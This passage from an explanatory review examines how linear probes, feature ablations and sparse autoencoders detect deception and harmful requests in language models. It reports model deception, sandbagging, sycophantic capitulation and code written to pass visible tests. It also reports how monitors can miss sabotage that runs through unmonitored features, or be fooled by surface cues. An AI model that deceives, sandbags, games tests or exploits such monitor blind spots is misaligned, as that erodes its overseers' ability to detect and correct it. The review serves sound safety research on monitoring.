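| Misleading the user about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.74, 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.55 |
| Choosing answers it believes are wrong in a harmful context | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.15 |

INLP barely changed the results, which Moustafa and colleagues take as a sign that deception is partly distributed over many directions. The evidence is weak, because the ordinary probe was clearly better than guessing at both layers only on the first kind of lie. An AUROC of 0.14 is so far below guessing that the probe must have picked up a systematic signal, but one that went with lying in the training data and with honesty in the test data. Even if such a signal remains after any number of projections, that doesn't show that many directions represent deception.

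### Why one projection can replace a hundred

Even without quirks in the data, the number of rounds is not a count of signals. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if the average activation vector is the same for every class. This holds for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as log loss.

With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average score. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score for the class's average activation vector. If deceptive and honest conversations have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, *c*, so the probe's loss is no lower than if it output *c* for every conversation. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, some linear probe has a lower log loss than any constant guess.

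When a label has two classes, the class averages differ along only one direction. Projecting out that direction makes the averages equal, so a single projection is enough however many rounds INLP would take. With *k* classes, making the averages equal requires removing at most *k* − 1 directions. Many projections do this, and LEACE computes the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

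INLP takes longer because a classifier's weights usually don't point along the line between the class averages. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first tracking intent and the second tracking wording. Deceptive conversations average (1, 1) and honest ones average (−1, −1), with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Logistic regression gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second because it is less noisy, and reaches 87% accuracy. After the auditor projects out that direction, a new probe still reaches about 65%, so INLP needs a second round. That round removes the only remaining dimension, which reduces every activation vector to zero.

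If the auditor projects out (1, 1) instead, both classes have the same average and the same spread, and no linear probe does better than guessing. On the same data, the count is two with INLP and one with this projection. A count of one doesn't mean there was only one signal, since this projection removed the label information from both intent and wording.

A single signal can also look like a hundred separate ones. Suppose deceptive activations differ from honest ones only by a shift of length 1 in one direction. In a space of 100 dimensions, we can choose 100 mutually perpendicular axes that all make the same angle with that direction. The shift moves the activations by 0.1 along each axis, so each of the 100 axes weakly predicts the label.

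Experiments support the theory. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiments on word vectors. A single projection, which removed the difference between the two class averages, did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP had also improved some measures of word similarity and bias, but they got the same improvements by adding random projections to their single one, so INLP's extra rounds had much the same side effects as deleting random directions.

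The choice of method can also change the conclusion of an ablation. Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 part-of-speech categories from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, where it had been mild until layer 8. An auditor using INLP would have placed the model's use of grammar in the wrong part of the network, because much of the damage came from deleting other information.

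Boxo and colleagues' result still suggests that retraining can replace the direction a probe reads, but it does not suggest that the model has nearly 100 separate representations of deception.

### What a single projection leaves behind

Information about a label can remain after the class averages have been made equal. In the word-vector experiment, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy after INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance. The figure was 81.6% after Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection. If an auditor erases a signal this way, a detector that is itself a neural network can still use it.

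The theorem is also about loss, not accuracy. Suppose that along some direction, 90% of deceptive conversations are at 1 and the rest at −9, while 90% of honest ones are at −1 and the rest at 9. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression gives the direction no weight, even though a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of conversations correctly. The few examples on the wrong side are so far from the threshold that they cancel out the rest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC and notes that the guarantee covers only the data used to compute the projection. A probe that falls to guessing on those data does so by construction, so the result isn't evidence about new conversations.

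They also prove that a signal can survive within subgroups after it is erased overall. Suppose role-play is more common in deceptive conversations, and an auditor erases it so that activations have the same average with and without role-play. Conversations with role-play still include a larger share of deceptive ones. So if role-play made no difference to the average within both the deceptive and the honest group, the overall averages could match only if the two groups had the same average, and then no linear probe could detect deception. If a linear probe can still detect deception, another can therefore still detect role-play within at least one of the two groups.

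He and colleagues found such leftovers in all four image models they tested, across 85 pairs of facial attributes. They also tried to erase information about chest tubes from the representations of X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung. When they tested all patients together, the erasure seemed to have worked, because the edited representations predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. But they could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who has erased role-play should therefore test for it separately in deceptive and honest conversations.

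### Different vectors with similar effects

Researchers also look for the direction of a trait by changing the monitored model's behavior. They add a *steering vector* to its activations as it runs, and if its answers become more polite, they may call this the politeness direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior cannot single out one such vector. For a small change, the effect on the output is approximately

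*change in output* = α*Jv*

where *v* is the vector, α is the strength of steering, and *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each activation. If *J* turns some other vector *u* into zero, then *v* and *v* + *u* have the same effect. In a large model, they argue, there are many such vectors.

They tested this on two models with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed one vector from the average difference between contrasting prompts and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet classifier scores for the trait differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations between answers steered with one vector and answers steered with the other. Differences below 0.2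 conventionally count as negligible.

This is good evidence that trait scores cannot identify the vector, but not that the outputs were the same. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, the model's next-token scores changed by 54 to 105% as much as they did under steering. A vector that *J* maps to zero would have barely changed them. The main comparison also tests the two vectors against each other rather than against the unsteered model, so a small difference could partly mean that neither changed the trait much.

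### Many circuits for one task

The same ambiguity affects larger explanations, such as *circuits*. A circuit is a subnetwork that is supposed to carry out a particular task. Researchers usually look for one by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether what remains can still do the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

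In this network, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Méloux and colleagues then tried to explain each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 explanations per circuit that fitted the activations. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

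These numbers overstate the variety if many of the circuits share most of their connections. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks (up to four) at once. Language models learn many tasks, so counts from small networks trained on one or a few tasks may not apply to them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for circuits that overlap little but complete the same kind of sentence. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges, the connections between components. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of roughly 32,500, and shared only 96. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above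 the other name in every test sentence.

Accuracy fell to 46.2% when the researchers removed only the first circuit, and to 45.8% when they removed only the second. Guessing gives 50%. An auditor who had found just one of the circuits would have seen that the model could do the task with only that circuit and failed without it, and could easily have concluded that it was the only mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three edges. They could remove any one of the three from the network and still find other circuits that did the task well. This does not show that the intact model uses all these circuits equally. The search can select any combination of thousands of edges that does the task on its own, so it may assemble a path that matters little in normal operation.

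Another GPT-2 study, Munigety's *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), tested individual features on the same task. Munigety trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some features responded strongly when a particular name was the answer. Removing fifteen of these features at once reduced accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways.

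Redundancy is only part of the explanation. The ten strongest features each responded to a different name, and removing one had almost no effect on sentences with other answers. For any given sentence, removing all fifteen may therefore have had little more effect than removing the one that matched its answer. Also, before any features were removed, the model typically gave the right name about 40 times the probability of the wrong one. Removing the matching feature roughly halved this ratio, which is a large effect, but it rarely changed the answer, so counting correct answers missed most of the effect.

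### Does a detector need a unique explanation?

One pragmatic reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that several explanations can be acceptable if each one lets people predict or control the network. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

The reply works for some uses of a detector. An operator who wants to flag conversations like those in the tests can use any of several equally accurate directions, and an explanation based on any one of them may predict the alarms well enough. But the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while two directions in a language model may agree only on the conversations the developer collected.

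Munigety's ten strongest features detected their own names with an AUROC of 1.00, even after Munigety reworded the sentences. The claim that these features represent the answer would have passed every test on the original 16 names. On eight new names, the model still answered every sentence correctly, but the strongest feature for each name was now one of three other features. An operator who monitored only the original ten could have missed the new names.

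A deception probe could fail in the same way if a new kind of lie moved the activations along a direction that the probe does not read. It could also fail if further training happened to suppress the direction it does read. The model could then keep deceiving while other directions still indicated deception, and only a detector that read one of those directions would detect it.

The probe's weights tell the auditor which direction it reads, but not what will move activations along that direction in a new conversation.

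## Does a feature that changes the monitored model's behavior also drive the detector?

A feature that changes the monitored model's behavior does not necessarily drive the detector. When an auditor erases a direction from the model's activations as it runs, this can change both the detector's score and the model's own behavior. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the detector is a probe whose score is the first coordinate, and the model lies whenever the second is positive. In the test data, deceptive runs are at (1, 1) and honest runs at (−1, −1). If the auditor sets the first coordinate to zero, the probe gives every run the same score, but the model lies as often as before. If the auditor sets the second to zero instead, the model stops lying, but the probe still flags the same runs.

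In practice the two outcomes are harder to separate, because a model that stops lying writes different text. A probe that reads activations from the new text may give a lower score even if it doesn't use the erased direction. To measure the effect on the detector alone, the auditor can run the model over a fixed transcript with and without the ablation. The layer also matters, because erasing a direction after the layer the probe reads can change the model's answer but not the probe's score on a fixed text.

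An effect on detection is easy to mistake for an effect on the model's behavior. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a small language model (82 million parameters). In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features that responded more to false statements than to true ones, then trained the model further on false statements. A "deception score" compared how strongly features responded to false and true statements. It fell after each removal and recovered during the training. Kapelko interprets the recovery as the model regaining its ability to deceive, but the score measures how well the features detect deceptive text, not how often the model's own answers are false.

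### Amnesic probing

The distinction goes back to research on grammar. Probes could find grammatical information in BERT's activations, but this didn't show that BERT used it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether it did by removing the information with INLP, the repeated projection from the previous section, and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

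| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal (always guessing the commonest label) | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

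A probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations fairly well, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

These figures come from BERT's last layer, so they show only that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries after that point. When the researchers hid the words and removed the boundaries from the middle layers, word prediction got somewhat worse. Later layers can also rebuild what an auditor removes. After the researchers erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. A model that uses a feature may therefore behave almost the same after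 an auditor removes it, because later layers can recover the information.

The random control proved essential when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With INLP, in two of the three experiments, removing random directions did more damage than removing the grammatical information. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, accuracy fell to 8.7% after the targeted removal and to 4.7% after the random one, so the drop after the targeted removal was not evidence that BERT used those relations.

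Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried the more precise kind of projection, based on category averages. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random directions. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points rather than 85. The researchers also gave the correct labels back to the edited model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to about 97% with the precise method and 87% with INLP, which had evidently destroyed other information.

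Removal tests whether a model needs some information. *Activation patching* swaps activations between two inputs that differ in the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior. Neither method measures what a separate detector reads.

### A truth probe split into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes in one experiment. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

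To find out which features the probe reads, they used an SAE with a dictionary of 16,384 features. Each feature *i* has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ and an activation *f*ᵢ that depends on the input. With probe weights *w*, the score is approximately

*score* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*w* · *d*ᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features in two ways. The first used the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The second used the model's sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change in *f*ᵢ would change the model's preference for "True" over "False".

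The rankings shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap of about 12% is small, but it is far more than chance would produce.

They then removed features by subtracting *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the shared features changed the probe's score by only 0.05 relative to its original size, compared with 0.24 for the probe-only features.

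Of 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 were from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model honest. The shared features pushed the model toward answering "True", whether or not that was a lie. An auditor who counted only flips could easily have concluded that these features controlled deception.

### What the truth probe does and does not show

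The alignment ranking ignores how active each feature is. A feature that points exactly along the probe's weights adds nothing to the score if it is never active. To account for activity, Tiwari and colleagues also selected the features that contributed most to the probe's actual scores. The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
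|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's scores | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the first row had the largest effects on both the detector and the model. The features most aligned with the probe moved the detector's score less than half as much, so alignment was a poor guide even to the detector. Erasing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe does detect something that the model uses. The experiment is therefore better evidence against identifying features from a probe's weights alone than against this probe.

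Some of the differences are also less stable than the main result suggests. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removing more features did not always flip more answers. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 shared features removed but fell to 10% with all 126, because removing the last ones pushed answers back the other way. These results come from one layer of one model that was following an instruction to deceive, and Tiwari and colleagues do not claim to have found how deception works in general.

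The analysis left out a second probe, fitted by logistic regression, because its most important features depended on the penalty on large weights, much as Bensmail's top-ranked genes did. Of the 30 features with the most weight under no penalty, only about four were still in the top 30 under the strongest penalty, although accuracy on the training data never fell below 98%. It makes little sense to ask whether "the features the probe relies on" drive the model's behavior if an arbitrary setting determines which features those are.

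An SAE can also miss most of the information a detector uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's approximation, the gap between the probe's scores for cheating and honest code shrank to 26% of its original size. Removing 50 selected features flipped 32.7% of the probe's verdicts on the approximation but only 2.1% on the real activations. An auditor who tested only the approximation would greatly overestimate how much the deployed probe relied on those features.

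A feature can be useful to a detector without controlling the model's behavior, partly because features have different roles. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect the words the model produces next. One input feature responded strongly to words such as "primary". Amplifying it did not make the model write sensibly about that topic, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". A detector could still use such a feature to recognize the topic.

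### Directions that predict behavior without affecting it

Erasing a probe's whole direction can also leave behavior unchanged. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied cases where a model answers a trivia question correctly, the user objects, and the model sometimes capitulates and gives a wrong answer. For each model, they computed the average difference in activations between runs where it gave in and runs where it held firm on the same question. They tested how well this direction predicted capitulation on held-out questions, then erased it at every layer in three models.

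| Model | AUROC (threshold from shuffled labels) | Capitulation before erasure | Change after erasure, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (0.580) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (0.602) | 21.2% | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (0.574) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions predicted capitulation better than chance, but only the strongest had a clear effect on it. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, but not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects behavior.

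The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. With only three models and one positive result, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the phrase boundaries in BERT were easy to detect yet had no effect at the last layer. The interval for the smallest model also includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction might matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is stronger evidence that a direction can be predictive without affecting the model's behavior, because its interval excludes a reduction that large. However, about 13% of Llama's answers degenerated into repetition, both with and without the erasure.

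The directions may also partly reflect the user's wording rather than the model's tendency to give in. Aamir and Bin Adil used four types of objection, such as a plain expression of doubt or an appeal to an expert. They used each type only once per question, so any two runs they compared on the same question had different types of objection. If some types work better than others, the user's wording would help predict whether the model gives in. Wording is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the directions they computed within each type of objection pointed broadly the same way.

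### What should replace a removed signal?

The measured effect on behavior also depends on what the auditor replaces the signal with. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input, and *spoofing* is the misleading information that the replacement value itself passes to the rest of the network.

Suppose a component always outputs 9 or 11, and later layers depend on which value they get. Setting the output to 10 deletes that information. Setting it to 0 does too, but it also gives the later layers a value far outside the range they received in training, and that alone may make the model fail. Resampling, the equivalent of shuffling, avoids unfamiliar values but can make the model treat one input as another.

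Li and Janson propose replacing the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimizes the average difference between the ablated and the original model's outputs

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it might take, and the optimal constant does at most that much. The optimal constant carries no information about the input, just like zeroing, averaging or resampling, so any extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

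The extra damage can be most of the total. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 on the same name-completion task as Chen and colleagues. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as using its average. The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a method that takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names, which disturbs little else. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant and 0.590 for zero.

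A linear probe is less sensitive to the choice of constant than the monitored model is. At the layer the probe reads, changing the constant shifts every score by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. The monitored model still has many nonlinear layers to run, where the constant can have a large effect. Zeroing a signal may therefore exaggerate how much more it matters to the model than to the detector, because part of the difference is spoofing.

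Tiwari and colleagues' method amounts to setting features to zero, a fairly natural value for SAE features because most are inactive on any given input. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain their result either. Removing the shared features took away 5.7% of the activations' length on average, while removing the features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% but flipped fewer answers.

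### Must the feature be active whenever a model misbehaves?

Some safety arguments depend on a stronger claim than any of these experiments tested. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. In one, Roger Grosse describes a developer who monitors features such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan" and argues that the model could not commit sabotage without activating the monitored features. To support this claim, the developer would switch off the features in test models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If this stopped the misbehavior in every test model, the developer would treat the features as necessary for it. Grosse presented all this as hypothetical.

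A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* objected that such tests could not show with near certainty that a feature is necessary for sabotage, because some other combination of features might also produce it. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models improved, because more capable models could find more ways to commit sabotage.

An example with two features shows the gap in the inference. Suppose a model commits sabotage if either *F* or *G* is active, but only *F* is active in the test models. Switching off *F* stops the sabotage in every test. In use, *G* may be active without *F*, and a monitor that reads only *F* then misses the sabotage.

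Redundancy can also cause the opposite error. If *F* and *G* are both active in every act of sabotage, switching off *F* changes nothing because *G* still causes the sabotage, yet a monitor that reads *F* would catch every case. A successful ablation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a reliable monitor. Even if sabotage always requires *F*, *F* might be active at a level too low to trigger the alarm.

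Another commenter in the same discussion was more optimistic, on two conditions. The feature would have to be necessary for misbehavior in every case in a diverse, realistic set of test models, and researchers would have to find it with very little optimization on those cases. The second condition matters because a search through thousands of features can find one that fits the tests by chance. If both conditions held, the commenter would be more than about 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model. But the commenter doubted that researchers would find such a feature. It might also raise too many false alarms, or the test models might coordinate to misbehave through one particular feature, which would make the monitor look better than it was.

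The small number of test models also limits the evidence. For the three models imagined in the sketch, a third commenter gave a naive estimate of a one-third chance that monitoring would fail completely in use, even if it worked on all three. Three successes are weak evidence because a method that fails on a third of all models still has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of working on three models drawn at random. A developer would need 29 successful tests to have less than a 5% chance of missing a 10% failure rate. Both calculations assume that the test models are independent and represent the deployed model well, which may not be true of deliberately trained models.

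The developer also has to find the features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a feature for harmful intent should almost never be active in ordinary use, while methods such as SAEs generally learn only features that are active in their training data. Researchers would therefore have to look for it under artificial conditions, such as in transcripts of harmful behavior that the model did not write, and hope that it worked the same way in ordinary use. Features that are also active in harmless contexts are easier to find. For example, a feature that is active when a model lies while playing a shady car salesman might also be active when it falsely claims that some code is safe. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to consider such transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

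A reply defending the sketch acknowledged that finding these features was an open problem. It suggested that a rule might combine several features, for example by flagging a model only when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This could reduce false alarms from fiction, but the detector could then miss sabotage if a model planned real harm while treating it as part of a story.

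### Can a detector work without reading a cause?

It can, but it doesn't have to. An operator who only wants to flag misbehavior needs a signal that is present when the model misbehaves and rare otherwise, whether or not that signal causes the misbehavior. Tiwari and colleagues' probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly, yet removing the probe's direction left more than 80% of the model's answers unchanged. Those answers did not depend on the direction at the layer where it was removed, but the probe could still use it to tell the statements apart.

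Such a detector can fail because misbehavior can continue after the signal disappears. For example, a probe that reads the model's representation of a statement as false may miss a model that misleads people with true statements. A detector that reads a cause of the misbehavior has some protection, because a model cannot keep misbehaving by that route without the cause, but it has no protection against a model that uses another route. In both cases, the operator has to test the detector on kinds of misbehavior absent from its training data, because an ablation on the original conversations cannot show whether the signal will accompany new kinds of misbehavior.

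## What do detectors of deception and harmful requests turn out to rely on?

Researchers have tested what detectors rely on by editing their input text or using data from another source. Many detectors of harmful requests depended on sentence form and alarming words, and some deception probes flagged sarcasm, recited text and other false statements that misled nobody. Other detectors kept most of their accuracy on new data. In some of the failures, a better detector would have fit the training data equally well.

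### Sentence form and alarming words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Each training set combined one collection of harmless instructions with one collection of harmful requests. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out examples from the same two collections. But they flagged only 0 to 43% of requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two harmful collections they had not been trained on. Using a larger model did not reliably help, and in the Llama 3.1 family, probes on the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than those on the 8-billion-parameter one.

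A badly placed threshold cannot explain all of this. A probe whose threshold was too high would still flag a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on Dolly, a new collection of harmless instructions. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless instructions. One probe flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones.

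To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. A request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their form as well. The table shows the share of correct classifications for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

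| Monitored model and test set | Original requests | Harmless content, same form | Harmless content, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

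The first edit is strong evidence against these probes because it removed the harm and most verdicts stayed the same. But some rewrites may have been odd enough to confuse a probe, since GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret because these probes also classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. They may classify almost anything as harmless if it doesn't resemble the harmful requests in their training data. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would have tested this. If the probes had stopped flagging those too, the 83 to 100% in the last column would be weak evidence that they can recognize harmless content.

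The probes also responded to individual words. XSTest, a set of test prompts, includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40 to 80% of these questions.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on the original data, which they take as a sign that the probes use similar surface patterns. But as in the *A* and *B* example, equal accuracy can't show that, because a probe that recognized harm perfectly would score about the same as a word counter on data where the words are enough to identify harmful requests. The evidence that the probes rely on surface patterns comes from the edited requests, which separate harm from form.

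### Did the training data reward the wrong cue?

To fix such a probe, a developer needs to know whether the training data rewarded the wrong cue (a structural failure) or merely allowed it (underspecification).

Wang and colleagues' results point to underspecification. They trained probes on four collections of requests, two harmful and two harmless. When they asked three of the models whether the requests were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of each collection. A detector that judged requests by their harm could therefore have done about as well on the training data as one that judged them by their form.

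The probes nevertheless failed in much the same way at the first, middle and last layers, in base and chat models, and with three types of classifier. When every version of a detector fails in the same way, the usual explanation is that the training data rewarded reliance on a particular cue. But ambiguous data can have the same effect if training always resolves the ambiguity in the same way. In the earlier experiments that set text features against each other, probes mostly learned whichever feature shifted the average activations most. If sentence form shifts them more than harm does, every probe can end up relying on form.

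The remedy for an underspecified problem is to add examples in which the two signals disagree. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes entirely on such examples, the 450 prompts in XSTest. XSTest matches its harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, so the words alone are a poor guide to the label. Tsatsos tested every probe on types of prompt left out of its training data, and compared it with a classifier that counts short strings of characters.

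A second test used OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts. The AUROC in the table measures how well each detector separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in each set.

| Detector | XSTest AUROC | OR-Bench AUROC | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
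| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

A probe that clearly beats a text-only classifier must use something the classifier misses, though that could be grammar or word order rather than harm. On XSTest, all four probes clearly beat the classifier, by 0.15 to 0.20, but on OR-Bench their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged about a third of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were reacting at least partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds. Contrasting examples seem to have helped, but they did not produce a probe that recognizes harm in general.

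The probes' threshold did not transfer to another dataset either. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The probes did carry over to new versions of the models. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to two models made by training the base model further. One was a chat model, and the other was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe can still work after such a rotation because movement at right angles to its weights doesn't change its output. Under simple assumptions, a rotation of 35 degrees would leave it with 82% of the separation between the classes. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98%. An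 operator who updates a model may therefore be able to keep the probe, at least when both versions come from the same pretraining run.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme dependence on words. When the researchers removed highly predictive words from prompts, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The researchers describe such probes as sophisticated keyword counters. The probes clearly depended on the removed words, but they also responded to something else. A detector that only counted those words would have fallen to about 0.5, which is chance. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones nearly every time, so the edited text still contained a strong signal that pointed the wrong way. In a small pilot, the researchers trained a probe on pairs of prompts that shared a vocabulary but differed in intent, and it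 did much better on pairs of this kind.

### Clues in the surrounding text

A deception probe can read the activations of every token in a conversation, including those of an instruction to deceive. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much probes depend on such tokens when detecting three behaviors: bias, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behavior, such as those in the system prompt (the operator's instructions) or the model's written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely hide such tokens when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output, so a comparison in which only the probe can read them would favor the probe.

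The researchers also trained models to show these behaviors without putting them into words. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 on unfiltered text to 0.58 on these models for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. This fits the idea that the probes had relied on the text. Part of the drop could also come from the extra training, which changes a model's activations.

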